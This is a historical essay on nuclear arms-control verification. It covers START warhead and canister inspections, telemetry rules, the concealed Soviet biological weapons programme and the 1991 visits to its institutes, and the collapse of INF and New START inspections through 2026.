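The method depended on the size of the cover, which caused a long dispute over the SS-25, a missile counted as having one warhead. Russia's cover for it was 229 centimetres long and more than 130 centimetres across, according to measurements published by the U.S. Department of Defense. Those outside measurements would not rule out two warheads side by side if each were, say, 50 centimetres wide at its base. But the cover's rear section contained a ring only 87 centimetres across on the inside, too narrow for two such warheads side by side. Measuring the ring still could not rule out every arrangement in so long a cover, and the United States expected Russia to add visual checks and seals.

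The Americans made a similar accommodation for their Trident II submarine missile. In the U.S. Department of Defense's *Coordinated Plenary Statement on Reentry Vehicle Inspections of Trident II SLBMs* (2005), the United States promised that the missile would carry no more than eight warheads. According to a copy on the news site Scoop, there was an extra step after the usual 15 minutes, in which two pairs of inspectors watched American staff measure the distance from the top of the hard cover to the top of the missile's third stage. That distance helped show how much space was hidden. The inspectors could examine the measuring device first, but only the American staff operated it.

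Each inspection covered one missile. If one missile in ten had carried extra warheads and inspectors had chosen at random, ten inspections would have had about a 65% chance of catching at least one. Thirty inspections over three years would have raised the chance to about 96%. A small violation might have escaped notice for a while, but one large enough to matter would have been hard to keep hidden.

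### Handing over the telemetry tapes

START replaced SALT II's disputed clause on encryption with much stricter rules. A state testing a long-range missile had to broadcast all the readings from the missile's onboard instruments. It could not encrypt them, jam the signal, or send it in a narrow beam that only its own receivers could pick up. It also could not store the readings in a capsule for its engineers to recover later. After each flight, it had to give the other side tapes of the broadcast and data to help interpret them.

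The tapes made American analysts less dependent on listening posts near the test range, and Washington had less need to hint at what its receivers could pick up. Analysts needed the data to check throw-weight and to count how many times a missile simulated releasing a warhead, since each simulated release still counted as a warhead.

Despite the ban, each side could encrypt its readings or store them in a capsule on up to 11 test flights a year, and a flight that used both methods counted twice. No more than four of the 11 could involve any one type of missile that had been tested with a MIRV bus. A state could therefore protect some secrets but could not hide a long series of MIRV tests. Engineers also remained free to choose what to measure, so they could keep a reading from the other side if they were willing to go without it themselves.

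### Measuring canisters without X-raying them

Mobile missiles were the hardest to count because they could leave their bases. START confined each group of up to ten truck-mounted missiles to an area of no more than five square kilometres, except during permitted movements. Up to seven times a year, either side could ask the other to display mobile missiles to its satellites, as under the INF Treaty, and could now ask to see bombers too. The treaty also required a unique identifier on every mobile missile and allowed permanent monitoring at the plants that assembled the missiles.

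The American monitors at Votkinsk had been using the CargoScan X-ray machine to look for banned SS-20s under the INF Treaty. From January 1995 they also worked there under START, which gave them no right to X-ray missiles. They measured and looked at each canister and recorded the missile's identifier, according to *Continuous Portal Monitoring under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START)*, a fact sheet from DTRA, the Pentagon agency that later took over American inspections. The monitors could also look inside any vehicle large enough to hold a missile.

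This narrower access suited the new task. START permitted the SS-25, and once a canister left the plant with a missile inside, the treaty counted it as containing a missile until the host launched or removed the missile. The monitors needed to count the canisters, not to identify the missile in each one. Inspectors could later read the identifiers at missile bases, and a missile whose identifier was missing from the records would have been evidence of secret production.

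The United States ended up with more access than Russia. Until May 1995, American monitors also worked at Pavlograd in Ukraine, which had assembled another mobile missile. Russia's right to monitor a plant at Promontory, Utah, ended in April 2001, after the United States had stopped making the missile concerned. INF monitoring ended a month later, leaving American monitors at Votkinsk under START I but no Russian monitors at any American plant.

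### Suspect sites that both sides had listed

In START, a "suspect-site inspection" was a short-notice visit to a plant on an agreed list. Washington had proposed a broader right to follow up any suspicion in 1987, but then dropped it. The list had three sites for each side, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*. Inspectors could visit the same plant no more than twice a year and could look only for mobile missiles, their first stages and the motors for those stages.

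If analysts saw something worrying anywhere else, their government could raise it in the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission, START's equivalent of the SALT commission. The host could offer a "special access visit" but did not have to. A state that wanted to build missiles secretly would have done so away from the listed plants, where the other side had to rely on satellites and other intelligence.

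Negotiators agreed that, at the sites they visited, inspectors should be able to inspect any container large enough for an SS-25's first-stage motor. Soviet negotiators accepted this in practice but said that, for political reasons, the treaty could not state that anyone was looking for motors, because it did not limit motors. The text instead refers to an "agreed percentage" of the first stage's length, and the Soviet delegation would never confirm the percentage.

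### Preparing American sites for Soviet visitors

In August 1990, a year before the treaty was signed, the Pentagon set up the Defense Contractor Inspection Readiness Program to help companies protect secrets at plants that Soviet inspectors might visit. In autumn 1991 it expanded the work to cover its own sites and other treaties, under the name Defense Treaty Inspection Readiness Program. Specialists studied what an inspection could reveal, trained staff, and helped sites find affordable ways to protect military and commercial secrets.

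The treaty gave sites several ways to protect secrets during inspections. A listed missile plant might, for example, have a secret aircraft part in one of its workshops. If the workshop door was too small for a missile motor, the escort could have the inspectors measure the door and move on. If the part was large, staff could leave it covered and let the inspectors measure the outside to confirm that it was not a missile. They could also move it behind a partition and show that the enclosed space was too small to hold one. Inspectors could speak to site staff only through escorts, and only escorts could take photographs.

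But the host had to satisfy the inspectors that a space or object was not hiding anything banned, and could not simply say the workshop was secret. The staff also had to plan ahead, because they had only hours between learning of a visit and meeting the team.

The first protection was control over who could visit. Each side could list up to 400 inspectors and 300 plant monitors, and the FBI checked the Soviet names. The United States could reject a proposed monitor for any reason, but an inspector only for reasons such as a criminal conviction or an earlier expulsion. The *Analysis* explains that inspectors raised fewer counterintelligence concerns than monitors because they made shorter visits and had less freedom to move around.

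### Keeping inspectors away from the B-2

The B-2 was the most secret American bomber. Its shape and skin make it hard for radar to detect, and inspectors who examined them up close might have learned why. The treaty avoided this by linking inspections to long-range nuclear cruise missiles. Because the United States had never tested one from a B-2, it did not have to exhibit the plane to Soviet inspectors or let them examine it at its bases. American escorts also did not have to say how many B-2s were present.

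The exception was the weapons storage areas at B-2 bases, which inspectors could search to make sure they held no long-range nuclear cruise missiles. In general, no more than four inspectors could enter a building, and they could select only a few objects for special checks. They could hold a neutron detector against the outside of a closed container. The U.S. State Department's *Annex 8 to the Inspection Protocol* sets the counting time at 150 or 1,000 seconds. If the detector registered a source, the host had to open the container.

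Washington could therefore keep the B-2 closed to inspection as long as it did not arm the plane with long-range nuclear cruise missiles. If it had ever tested such a missile from a B-2, the plane's bases would have become open to inspection like those of other nuclear bombers. Moscow could check this without seeing how the plane avoided radar, but it had to be able to detect a test, because searching the storage areas would not show what the plane had carried elsewhere.

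American bombers also flew conventional missions, as in the Gulf War of 1991, and the United States did not want inspectors arriving while crews were preparing for one. START let either side temporarily exempt an air base from data update inspections. The United States offered to limit how often and for how long bases could be exempted, but Soviet negotiators refused to write such limits down because doing so might seem to approve American wars in advance. The exemption therefore had few formal limits, although a state had to give its reason for using it.

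### The disputes and how they ended

By 2005 the State Department was reporting a significant number of old, unresolved complaints about Russia, according to The Washington Times (2010). The department could not tell whether Russia had exceeded the warhead limits. It also complained that Russia had not accounted for some truck-mounted missiles, had refused to let inspectors measure missile canisters and had not supplied some test data.

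The Department nevertheless concluded in 2005, and again in 2010, that Russia had stayed within START's central limits. *Russia Complied With START, State Dept. Says* (Collina and Crail, 2010) reports that the later finding covered the treaty's full 15 years. Rose Gottemoeller, the official responsible for verification, said the two sides had resolved most of their disputes, including the most serious ones, over warhead inspections and the movement of Russia's SS-27 mobile missiles. She was asking the Senate to approve New START at the time, so she had reason to present Russia's record favourably. But the 2005 finding came from an earlier administration, which was not seeking votes for New START.

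The complaints are compatible with the favourable verdict because inspections were only one source of evidence. Woolf writes that satellites and other national technical means supplied most of the information, while inspections helped confirm it. If an oversized cover prevented an inspector from ruling out a second warhead on one missile, analysts could still use flight-test data to judge whether Russian engineers had ever tested the SS-25 with more than one.

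Russia had its own complaints, including that the United States had converted five missile silos at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California to hold missile defence interceptors. It called the conversions "contrary to the provisions of the treaty". Gottemoeller said that neither side had ever accused the other of violating START, which is hard to reconcile with the Russian statement. The two governments never settled the matter under START, though New START banned further conversions of this kind.

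Moscow also said Washington had not proved that the B-1 bombers it had converted to conventional missions could never carry nuclear weapons again. American officials replied that they had made every deployed B-1 available for inspection and considered the matter closed. Inspectors could see what American crews had changed on the planes, but not whether the crews could reverse the changes. Gottemoeller said the issues still open in December 2009 "went away when START went out of force".

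## The Soviet biological weapons programme: a secret kept while missile sites were opened

In January 1991, while American monitors were measuring rail cars at Votkinsk, a small group of American and British experts began touring four Soviet biological institutes. All the time it was opening its missile bases, the Soviet Union had been running probably the largest biological weapons programme in history, in breach of a treaty it had helped to write. Moscow's acceptance of missile inspections did not mean it was open about all its weapons.

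### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling germs and toxins as weapons. Britain's original draft also banned research for such weapons and provided for verification, but American and Soviet negotiators took both out. President Nixon had already ordered an end to the American programme in November 1969.

At about the same time, Soviet leaders secretly decided to expand their biological weapons programme. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, writes that Soviet biology had fallen behind the West, and that scientists promoted genetic engineering by stressing its military uses. The army had been breeding dangerous strains by traditional selection since the late 1920s. The new programme was meant to alter germs' genes, for example to make them resistant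 to antibiotics.

In 1973 the government set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation for medical biotechnology. According to *The Cold War's Deadliest Secret* (Urban, 1993), it had 25,000 employees and a budget of 100 million roubles a year in the 1980s. Some of its roughly 50 establishments did only legitimate work. The Defence Ministry had separate institutes at Kirov, Sverdlovsk and Zagorsk, and a test site on an island in the Aral Sea.

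Ken Alibek, then called Kanatjan Alibekov, became Biopreparat's first deputy director in 1988. In the PBS Frontline interview *Dr. Kanatjan Alibekov*, he says the military stored about 20 tons of plague weapons at Kirov and 20 tons of smallpox weapons at Zagorsk, and destroyed its stocks in the late 1980s. No foreign inspector saw the stocks, so these figures depend on his account.

### Why satellites could not identify the programme

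Satellites could photograph Biopreparat's buildings but not show whether the tanks inside held vaccine or plague. Even someone watching the work inside might not have been able to tell. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat* (1986) describes peaceful and military disease research as "virtually indistinguishable", because doctors also need to know how large a dose causes infection and how a germ behaves in the air. In Vaynman and Volpe's terms, distinguishability was low and integration high.

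The best early clue was an accident in 1979, when anthrax killed at least 65 people in Sverdlovsk, downwind of a military biological facility. The first reports reached the West through an émigré newspaper in Frankfurt, according to the National Security Archive. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and some Western experts believed them. Christopher Davis, who worked in British defence intelligence, recalls in PBS Frontline's *Dr. Christopher Davis* that by the later 1980s his colleagues were sure there was a large offensive programme. They knew "quite a lot of the bones" but had little detail about the weapons.

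### What Vladimir Pasechnik revealed

On 7 October 1989, American scientists visited the Institute of Military Medicine in Leningrad during talks on controlling biological weapons, according to *Meeting of Working Groups of the US National Academy of Sciences* (1989). Later that month Vladimir Pasechnik defected to Britain. He ran a Biopreparat institute in the same city, and the official visit to the Institute of Military Medicine gave no indication of what his institute was doing.

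Pasechnik told British intelligence what Biopreparat was for and how it was organised. His own institute studied how to make germs more effective as weapons, using harmless vaccine strains because it was in the middle of a city. Obolensk, south of Moscow, worked with real plague and anthrax, and Koltsovo in Siberia worked with lethal viruses. From 1985 his institute concentrated on plague, and Biopreparat was trying to produce a strain that would resist Western antibiotics. He told Urban that this work was still unfinished when he left.

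The choice of diseases alarmed Davis most. Plague and smallpox spread from person to person, so they suited attacks on cities better than attacks on soldiers. Pasechnik doubted that the plague shells would work on a battlefield, because the fighting could be over before anyone fell ill.

### How much Gorbachev knew

Soviet leaders had been preparing for inspectors for several years. By November 1986 the Politburo was discussing when to destroy the biological stockpiles and the equipment for filling weapons, because it expected a chemical weapons treaty to bring foreign visitors. Alibek says the government asked Biopreparat in 1986 or 1987 whether it could open some sites without revealing their purpose, and many of his colleagues thought it could not.

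*Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) describes party papers that show how officials rejected a chance to be more honest. On 5 January 1990 the Foreign Ministry proposed telling the West that the Sverdlovsk outbreak was under investigation, and exchanging some information with the United States. Defence Minister Yazov objected that an exchange would contradict every Soviet statement that the country had never had biological weapons. The next day Viktor Karpov, a deputy foreign minister, withdrew the proposal as "unfortunate ambiguous wording". Two party officials, one of them Katayev, complained that Karpov had no right to disclose such information.

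On 14 May the British and American ambassadors formally protested in Moscow. The next day Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member responsible for the arms industry, sent Gorbachev the letter he had requested about the programme. Zaikov wrote that by 1985 the military had 12 recipes for biological weapons and the means to use them. But he left out or distorted so much that Hoffman cites the letter as evidence that Soviet officials lied to their president.

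Gorbachev therefore knew by mid-May 1990 that there had been an offensive programme. Less than three weeks later he discussed the subject privately with President Bush at Camp David. Urban reports that Gorbachev flatly denied the programme to Western leaders at summits, but also that his usual answer was a promise to look into it. A flat denial would have been a lie, given what Zaikov had told him.

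It is harder to say what he knew earlier. Given the Politburo discussions, he probably knew something about the programme, but he may not have known how large it was or that advanced research would continue after the army destroyed its stocks. The records of the original decisions are still secret.

Shevardnadze also took part in the concealment. According to his talking points, *Biological weapons*, he told Secretary of State Baker in August 1990, "We have no biological weapons". He offered visits to any biological facility the Americans had named. In his memoirs he alluded to an "unpleasant story" that might have made Baker doubt his honesty.

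Missile inspections exposed Soviet secrets, but the missiles were weapons that Moscow had been entitled to own. Opening Biopreparat honestly would have meant admitting that the Soviet Union had been breaking the convention since 1975. Shevardnadze had already admitted that the radar near Krasnoyarsk was a violation, but satellites had made its location impossible to deny, whereas in 1990 Moscow could still hope to explain away a set of laboratories. Gorbachev was also losing power at home and was less able to confront his generals than he had been in 1987.

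### Four institutes in January 1991

The visitors first had to agree on terms. Frank Malinoski, an American military medical researcher on the team, recalls in PBS Frontline's *Frank Malinoski* that Soviet officials stalled them in London for two weeks in December. Kelly, a British microbiologist who took part in all the visits, says in *The Trilateral Agreement* (2002) that the long negotiations gave the institutes time to clean up and prepare cover stories.

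The team of about a dozen had roughly two days at each site, and its hosts used up much of that time with speeches. The team could not use video cameras or study documents, and the hosts took any photographs. The two sides argued over whether the team could take samples.

At the first stop, an immunology institute near Chekhov, Davis noticed guns on the wall of the guardroom. Obolensk was far larger, with three floors of one building used for plague work. Officials there refused to let the visitors into the plague laboratories and some of the aerosol chambers, where researchers test how germs spread through the air. They said entry would require quarantine, an excuse Kelly calls spurious.

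The team did get into a steel chamber for explosive tests, but the lights were off, and the hosts said the bulb or switch was broken. When a colleague handed Davis a small torch, a Soviet official grabbed his hand and held on for several minutes, apparently fearing that the torch was a secret sampling device. The inner door was badly dented. Davis asked whether explosions had caused this, and the hosts said workmen had hammered the door to make it fit.

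At Koltsovo a member of the technical staff said the institute was working on smallpox, but senior officials contradicted him. The World Health Organization allowed only two laboratories, in Atlanta and Moscow, to hold the virus. Davis's group had to wait for about an hour while their hosts phoned for instructions. Alibek later explained that he had asked the Soviet health minister to transfer the Moscow stocks to Koltsovo, because an official collection there would provide cover for the secret work.

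At Pasechnik's old institute in Leningrad, officials said the explosive chambers were for agricultural projects and a milling machine was for grinding salt. Elsewhere the visitors found rooms without equipment, including an empty two-storey cold store, and got only vague answers about what had been there. When they asked about fermenters a storey and a half tall, the hosts said these were for defence against biological attack.

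The visitors concluded that Biopreparat was part of a huge offensive programme. Malinoski pointed out that American defensive research needed only two buildings at Fort Detrick in Maryland. But when an interviewer asked him what proved the Soviet explanations false, he began with earlier intelligence and Pasechnik's information. Kelly likewise says the visits confirmed what the two governments already believed but produced no "smoking gun". The dented door and the contradiction over smallpox were new evidence, but without Pasechnik's information the visitors might not have known what to ask about.

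### Soviet visitors in America

By late 1990 Soviet officials were asking for return visits. In December 1991 their team toured a test range at Dugway in Utah, the old weapons plant at Pine Bluff in Arkansas, a vaccine contractor in Pennsylvania, and Fort Detrick. They saw rusting weapons-filling lines and abandoned bunkers, but also working test grids at Dugway and equipment at Fort Detrick that could produce germs on a small scale. They claimed the United States was keeping its old programme ready to restart.

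Alibek was on the team and says he could see that the American programme had ended. He recalls a general, Valentin Yevstigneyev, threatening to fire subordinates who failed to find evidence of an active one. Alibek reported that there was none, left the army in January 1992 and defected to the United States that autumn.

The Soviet suspicion had some basis. Western visitors had treated test chambers and production equipment in Russia as signs of weapons work, and American officials now had to explain similar equipment. Before 1971, American intelligence had also fed Moscow false information suggesting that the United States was secretly continuing its programme. None of the available Politburo papers mentions this deception, so it is unclear whether it had any influence.

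### Yeltsin's admission and the 1992 agreement

In early 1992 the new Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, told British leaders privately that the programme had continued and that he would close it. He banned the work in April. The newspaper *Izvestiya* ran the headline "This Means Work Was Under Way And We Were Deceived", according to CBW Events' *USSR and the Biological Weapons Convention*.

By August new informants had persuaded the British and American governments that some of the work was going on without Yeltsin's knowledge. Their foreign ministers wrote to Moscow about a plague strain resistant to 16 antibiotics. Grigory Berdennikov, a Russian deputy foreign minister, admitted to Urban that his ministry could not find out what Biopreparat was doing: "When we speak to those people they say 'no'."

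In September 1992 the United States, Britain and Russia issued a joint statement, usually called the trilateral agreement. Russia agreed to allow visits to any non-military biological site at any time, as long as the visitors respected commercial secrets. The governments also planned to hold visits in all three countries and to set up working groups on military sites and past programmes.

The first result was a Russian inquiry at the Leningrad institute in November. According to Kelly, the American and British observers ended up asking the questions while the Russian investigators watched. The investigators found nothing wrong with the current work, and the observers left frustrated.

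The teams then visited four Russian sites in October 1993 and January 1994, including Obolensk for a return visit. At Pokrov, Berdsk and Omutninsk they found evidence of biological activity since 1975, such as large production lines in hardened buildings and space for weapon-filling machines. But two of the plants shared their grounds with other suspect organisations that legally counted as separate sites, so the teams would have had to give up a visit somewhere else to enter a neighbouring building.

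Russian teams then visited an American animal disease laboratory, Evans Medical in Liverpool and two sites belonging to the drug company Pfizer. Pfizer was worried about its commercial secrets and let the Russians in only after Vice-President Al Gore intervened. Evans had packaged anthrax vaccine for British troops, and with help from government advisers it showed the visitors that it was not making weapons. Kelly thinks the American drug industry's anger contributed to Washington's rejection in 2001 of a draft protocol that would have added verification to the convention.

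### Why the process stalled

Russian negotiators said that the early visits had led to false accusations because nobody had settled the definitions and procedures first. They wanted written rules before any visit to a military site. They also wanted access to American military laboratories abroad and argued that inspection should apply equally to everyone, but the agreement did not make clear whether Britain and the United States counted as one side or two.

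It was reasonable to ask for agreed rules first, and the missile treaties had set out such rules in great detail. But the proposed rules limited each visit to two days, defined sites narrowly and required both sides to approve the visit's objectives, so they would have protected a hidden programme as well as legitimate secrets. The Western governments also complained that Russia had not fully described its past work and had left the same people in charge. They wanted to investigate a specific violation, while Russia treated the visits as an exchange between equals.

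Talks in 1994 and 1995 did not resolve this. In April 1996 the Russian foreign minister, Yevgeny Primakov, wrote to his American counterpart, Warren Christopher, who did not reply. Most of the blame belongs to Russia, which never opened its military institutes. But Britain and the United States had other business with Russia and did not want to weaken Yeltsin, so neither kept up the pressure. Most detailed accounts come from Western participants and defectors, which makes it hard to tell how sincere the Russian complaints were.

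### What the defectors knew

The size rules that protected secrets at missile plants would not have worked for germs, because a pocket-sized vial can hold enough to start a culture. If a host withheld a room or a document, visitors had to rely on the host's explanation, which by then they did not believe.

Even inspectors who saw everything could still have been unsure what the work was for. Alibek gives the example of vaccinia, the virus used in smallpox vaccine. It is so similar to smallpox that a scientist who learns to alter one learns much about altering the other, and a colleague watching the experiment could not tell which result the scientist wanted. According to Kelly, every Russian site the teams visited could have served peaceful or military purposes. Western experts who had access to the findings still disagreed about whether the programme was active, dormant or beyond revival.

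Pasechnik and Alibek could say what the work was for because they had seen the orders and helped to carry them out. Pasechnik told the visitors where to look. Alibek accompanied the January 1991 tour as a host and later confirmed that his side had deceived the visitors.

But both men came from Biopreparat, and Zilinskas notes that even its managers were not cleared to know about the highest decisions. Neither man could say for certain how the army meant to use the weapons, and specialists still dispute whether the army ever had a long-range missile warhead for them. The officers who ran the military side of the programme have spoken about it only to deny that it existed or that it was offensive.

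## How inspection between Washington and Moscow ended, 2001 to 2026

The visits to biological institutes stalled because the governments never agreed on rules. Inspections under the missile treaties also ended, even though they had detailed rules that inspectors had followed for years. The INF Treaty's inspections ended on a date its negotiators had set in 1987. Inspections under New START, the 2010 successor to START I, stopped because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed.

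### The INF ban without inspectors

The INF Treaty allowed inspections for thirteen years after it took effect, so they ended in May 2001, but its ban on the missiles had no end date. Hidden SS-20s had seemed a small danger because they would need test flights. That need offered less protection against a new missile, because a government could test it while pretending it was something else.

According to press reports collected in the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2017), American officials had noticed worrying Russian activity by 2008. They raised it with Moscow in 2013, and in July 2014 they publicly accused Russia of testing a ground-launched cruise missile with a range the treaty banned. A cruise missile is like a small pilotless aircraft, powered by an engine for most of its flight. Russia called the missile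 the 9M729.

Daniel Coats, the director of national intelligence, explained the accusation in late 2018 in his office's statement *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia’s INF Treaty Violation*. The treaty let a state test a missile to any range from a fixed launcher on land if it meant to put the missile on ships or aircraft. Coats said Russia had fired the 9M729 well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then fired the same missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. The long flights could pass as tests of a naval missile and the short ones as tests of a permitted army missile. Together, the tests gave Russia a truck-mounted missile with a banned range.

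The accusation therefore depended on showing that both kinds of test used the same missile, but Coats did not say how American analysts knew this. Washington had given Moscow the coordinates of the tests, the names of the companies involved and the Russian designation of the launcher's chassis. Radar and satellite photographs would not normally show company names, so the evidence probably included intercepted communications or informants.

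Coats complained that Russia kept asking for more information so it could learn how the United States had detected the tests. A full answer could have exposed American methods, as in the dispute over encrypted telemetry in the 1980s. Outsiders had to take much of the case on trust, although it was more credible because both the Obama and Trump administrations made it. The treaty's joint commission met in November 2016 but did not resolve the dispute. By then, according to later reports, Russia was about to deploy the missile.

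### Why showing the missile's canister settled nothing

In early December 2018 the United States gave Russia 60 days to return to compliance. Reuters' *Russia Says it Won't Let U.S. Inspect Missile* (2018) reports that Sergei Ryabkov, a Russian deputy foreign minister, refused to let American inspectors see the missile. He said any inspections should take place in both countries, and complained that the Americans had refused Russian requests under another treaty to look inside American submarines.

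On 23 January 2019 the Russian Defence Ministry showed the 9M729's launcher and canister to journalists and foreign officers. It did not show the missile itself, according to The Diplomat's *Russia Holds Briefing on Alleged INF Treaty-Busting Missile* (2019). A diagram showed the 9M729 as 53 centimetres longer than the 9M728, an older missile that Russia said was legal, but with virtually the same engine and fuel tank. Russia said the extra length held a larger warhead and different guidance, and that the new missile had a range of 480 kilometres, ten less than the old one. Podvig (2019), in *Moscow shows the 9M729 missile*, thought it was now up to Washington to say exactly what was wrong with Russia's account.

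The American, British, French and German attachés had declined their invitations. The German foreign minister, Heiko Maas, said that "just looking at one missile won't be enough", according to RFE/RL, an American-funded broadcaster. Observers could not judge a missile's range through a closed canister. The treaty defined a cruise missile's range as the distance it could fly before its fuel ran out, which depends on the size of the tank, the engine's fuel consumption and the missile's weight and shape. Even an open missile would not have proved that Russia had used the same design in the long flights, and Coats said Russia refused to answer questions about those flights.

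A more useful inspection would have let the Americans choose a missile at an operational base, measure its tank and engine, and compare the measurements with data from the fixed-launcher tests. Neither government publicly proposed anything that thorough. The Western attachés also gave up a chance to ask questions, though by then Washington wanted Russia to destroy the missile rather than explain it. The United States gave formal notice of withdrawal in February 2019, and the treaty ended on 2 August.

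Better public evidence came from the war in Ukraine. A Ukrainian official said that Russia had fired the missile 23 times between August and October 2025, according to Reuters' *Russia uses missile in Ukraine that led Trump to quit nuclear treaty* (2025). Ukrainian prosecutors later told Reuters that one had flown more than 1,200 kilometres, two and a half times the range Russia had claimed. That figure comes from Russia's enemy, and a missile fired in 2025 may differ from those tested a decade earlier. But in *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026*, an independent estimate, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) consider photographs of debris enough to confirm that Russia used the 9M729. This evidence makes the American accusation much more credible than it was in 2019.

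### Russia's accusations against the United States

Russia had three main complaints about American compliance. It said that the launchers at an American missile defence site in Romania could fire Tomahawk cruise missiles, because American ships fired Tomahawks from the same family of launcher, the Mk 41. It also said that the target missiles in missile defence tests were banned ballistic missiles, and that armed drones met the treaty's definition of a cruise missile. Washington replied that the launchers in Romania lacked the software and equipment to fire Tomahawks, that the treaty allowed the target missiles, and that drones were aircraft that returned after a mission.

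Russia's complaint about the launchers was the hardest to dismiss, because satellites can't see software. Sixteen days after the treaty ended, the United States fired a Tomahawk from a Mk 41 launcher on land. The test showed that Russia's worry was technically reasonable, though it didn't prove that the Romanian site could do the same. Inspecting both the launchers and the 9M729 might have addressed each side's main complaint, if either government had still wanted to save the treaty.

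Moscow made a similar argument in 2025, when it dropped its voluntary moratorium on intermediate-range missiles. The United States had used its HIMARS rocket launcher to test a new army missile at a range of more than 499 kilometres. Russia noted that this test would have made every HIMARS a banned launcher under the old treaty's rules, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium*.

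### New START's eighteen inspections a year

New START took effect on 5 February 2011. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. START I had mostly assigned a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile, but New START counted the warheads actually on each missile. An inspector who looked under a missile's nose cone could now check the number of warheads the host had just declared for it.

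Each side could make 18 inspections a year, compared with 28 under START I. Ten were for bases with deployed weapons and eight for other sites, such as storage depots. The two governments exchanged data on their forces twice a year and notified each other when they moved or changed weapons. American monitors no longer lived at Votkinsk, because their right to do so had expired with START I in December 2009.

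The two countries carried out 328 inspections before the pandemic. Nine full years of quotas would come to

9 × 2 × 18 = 324,

so both sides were using practically all the visits they were allowed.

Russia's main complaint was about weapons the United States had converted so that they no longer counted. *The New START Treaty* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, says Moscow objected to the exclusion of 56 submarine launch tubes and 41 B-52H bombers, and calculated that the United States was 101 over the treaty's limit. The dispute was mostly about whether crews could reverse the conversions, an issue that had also caused trouble over the B-1 under START I. Russia had some grounds for concern. In July 2025 Congress provided $62 million for work on reopening the submarine tubes after the treaty expired, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. That work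 would probably take months or years, however.

### From a pandemic to a suspension

In March 2020 the two governments paused inspections because of Covid-19. They extended the treaty for five years in February 2021, but inspections had still not restarted when Russia invaded Ukraine a year later. As Washington pressed to resume them in August 2022, Russia declared its sites temporarily exempt from inspection. It said that Western visa and airspace restrictions kept its inspectors from reaching the United States, while American inspectors faced no such obstacle. Washington denied that the restrictions prevented Russian inspections.

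President Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START on 21 February 2023. He said Russia could not open its nuclear sites to Americans while Washington and its NATO allies were seeking its defeat in Ukraine, and he accused the West of helping Ukraine attack Russian bomber bases with drones. This is an acute form of the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe. An inspector at a bomber base might notice which planes were fit to fly or how well the crews protected them, and Russia feared that Ukraine would learn of it. The danger was real, since Ukrainian drones are believed to have destroyed seven bombers in June 2025.

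Security was one of Putin's reasons, but he was also using inspections to bargain over the war in Ukraine. The Federation of American Scientists lists his conditions for returning to the treaty as an end to American support for Ukraine and the inclusion of Britain and France in arms talks. Neither would have changed what an inspector could see at a Russian base. The long pause in inspections made bargaining easier, because he could refuse to readmit inspectors without expelling any.

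Russia stopped sending data, notifications and telemetry, and the United States responded in kind. Both said they would keep to the numerical limits.

### Expiry and the position in late 2026

In September 2025 Putin offered to observe New START's central limits for a year after the treaty expired, without verification, if the United States did the same. President Trump said the idea sounded good, but his government had not formally replied when the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, reports that Trump wanted a new treaty and that his officials wanted it to address China's growing arsenal and Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons, which New START had left out.

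Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said on 11 February that his country would respect the limits as long as the United States did. Six days later Assistant Secretary of State Christopher Yeaw denied that the two governments had any informal agreement, according to RFE/RL. Russia's promise is therefore unilateral, and Moscow can withdraw it. SAN's *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?* quotes Nikolai Sokov, a former Soviet and Russian arms negotiator, who thought that even a joint promise would be largely symbolic without inspections.

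Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They announced no concrete arms control agreement, and China still wanted the other two to make large cuts first, according to Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*. The next day Ryabkov said there was no reason to expect formal talks soon, either with the United States alone or among all three countries, according to Interfax's *Рябков не видит оснований для скорого возобновления диалога о ядерных вооружениях*. Without formal talks, new inspections are even further off.

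### What satellites can still count

Russia last supplied treaty data for 1 September 2022, when it declared 1,549 warheads on 540 missiles and bombers, one warhead below the limit. Adding two warheads to a single missile would have broken the treaty. In January 2025 the State Department said it could not determine whether Russia had stayed within the limit during 2024. It had high confidence that Russia had not committed a large-scale violation, but thought Russia might have gone slightly over the limit for part of the year. The Federation of American Scientists says this assessment relied on national technical means.

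Kristensen and colleagues use commercial satellite images to follow silos, submarine and air bases, and warhead storage sites. At Tatishchevo, for example, one missile regiment appears to have removed its old missiles to make way for new ones. But even the status of some silos is uncertain, and they can't tell whether a second regiment there is still active.

Warheads are much harder. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that Russia had about 1,796 deployed in early 2026, of which 892 were on land-based missiles, 704 on submarines and 200 at bomber bases. The notes to their table, *Russian nuclear forces, 2026*, show how much of this depends on assumptions. The table lists 40 SS-18s that could carry ten warheads each, but assumes five. It assumes four on each of the 112 Bulava missiles aboard operational submarines, which could carry six. If both assumptions were wrong and every missile were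 full, Russia would have

40 × (10 − 5) + 112 × (6 − 4) = 424

more deployed warheads, in silos and submarines that would look the same from above.

The table uses the lower numbers because Russia needed them to meet New START's limit of 1,550 warheads and says it still observes that limit. The estimate therefore can't independently show that Russia is keeping its promise, and it is also too rough to do so. The figures for land and submarine missiles add up to 1,596, about 3% over the limit, yet Kristensen and colleagues think Russia appears to be below it. Their estimate could easily be off by more than 3%.

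In March 2026 the American military command responsible for nuclear forces estimated that Russia had about 4,600 warheads, 2,600 of them for long-range weapons. It was the first such official figure in more than three decades, but it combines warheads on missiles with those in storage. Nobody outside Russia can now directly check how many warheads are on a particular missile.

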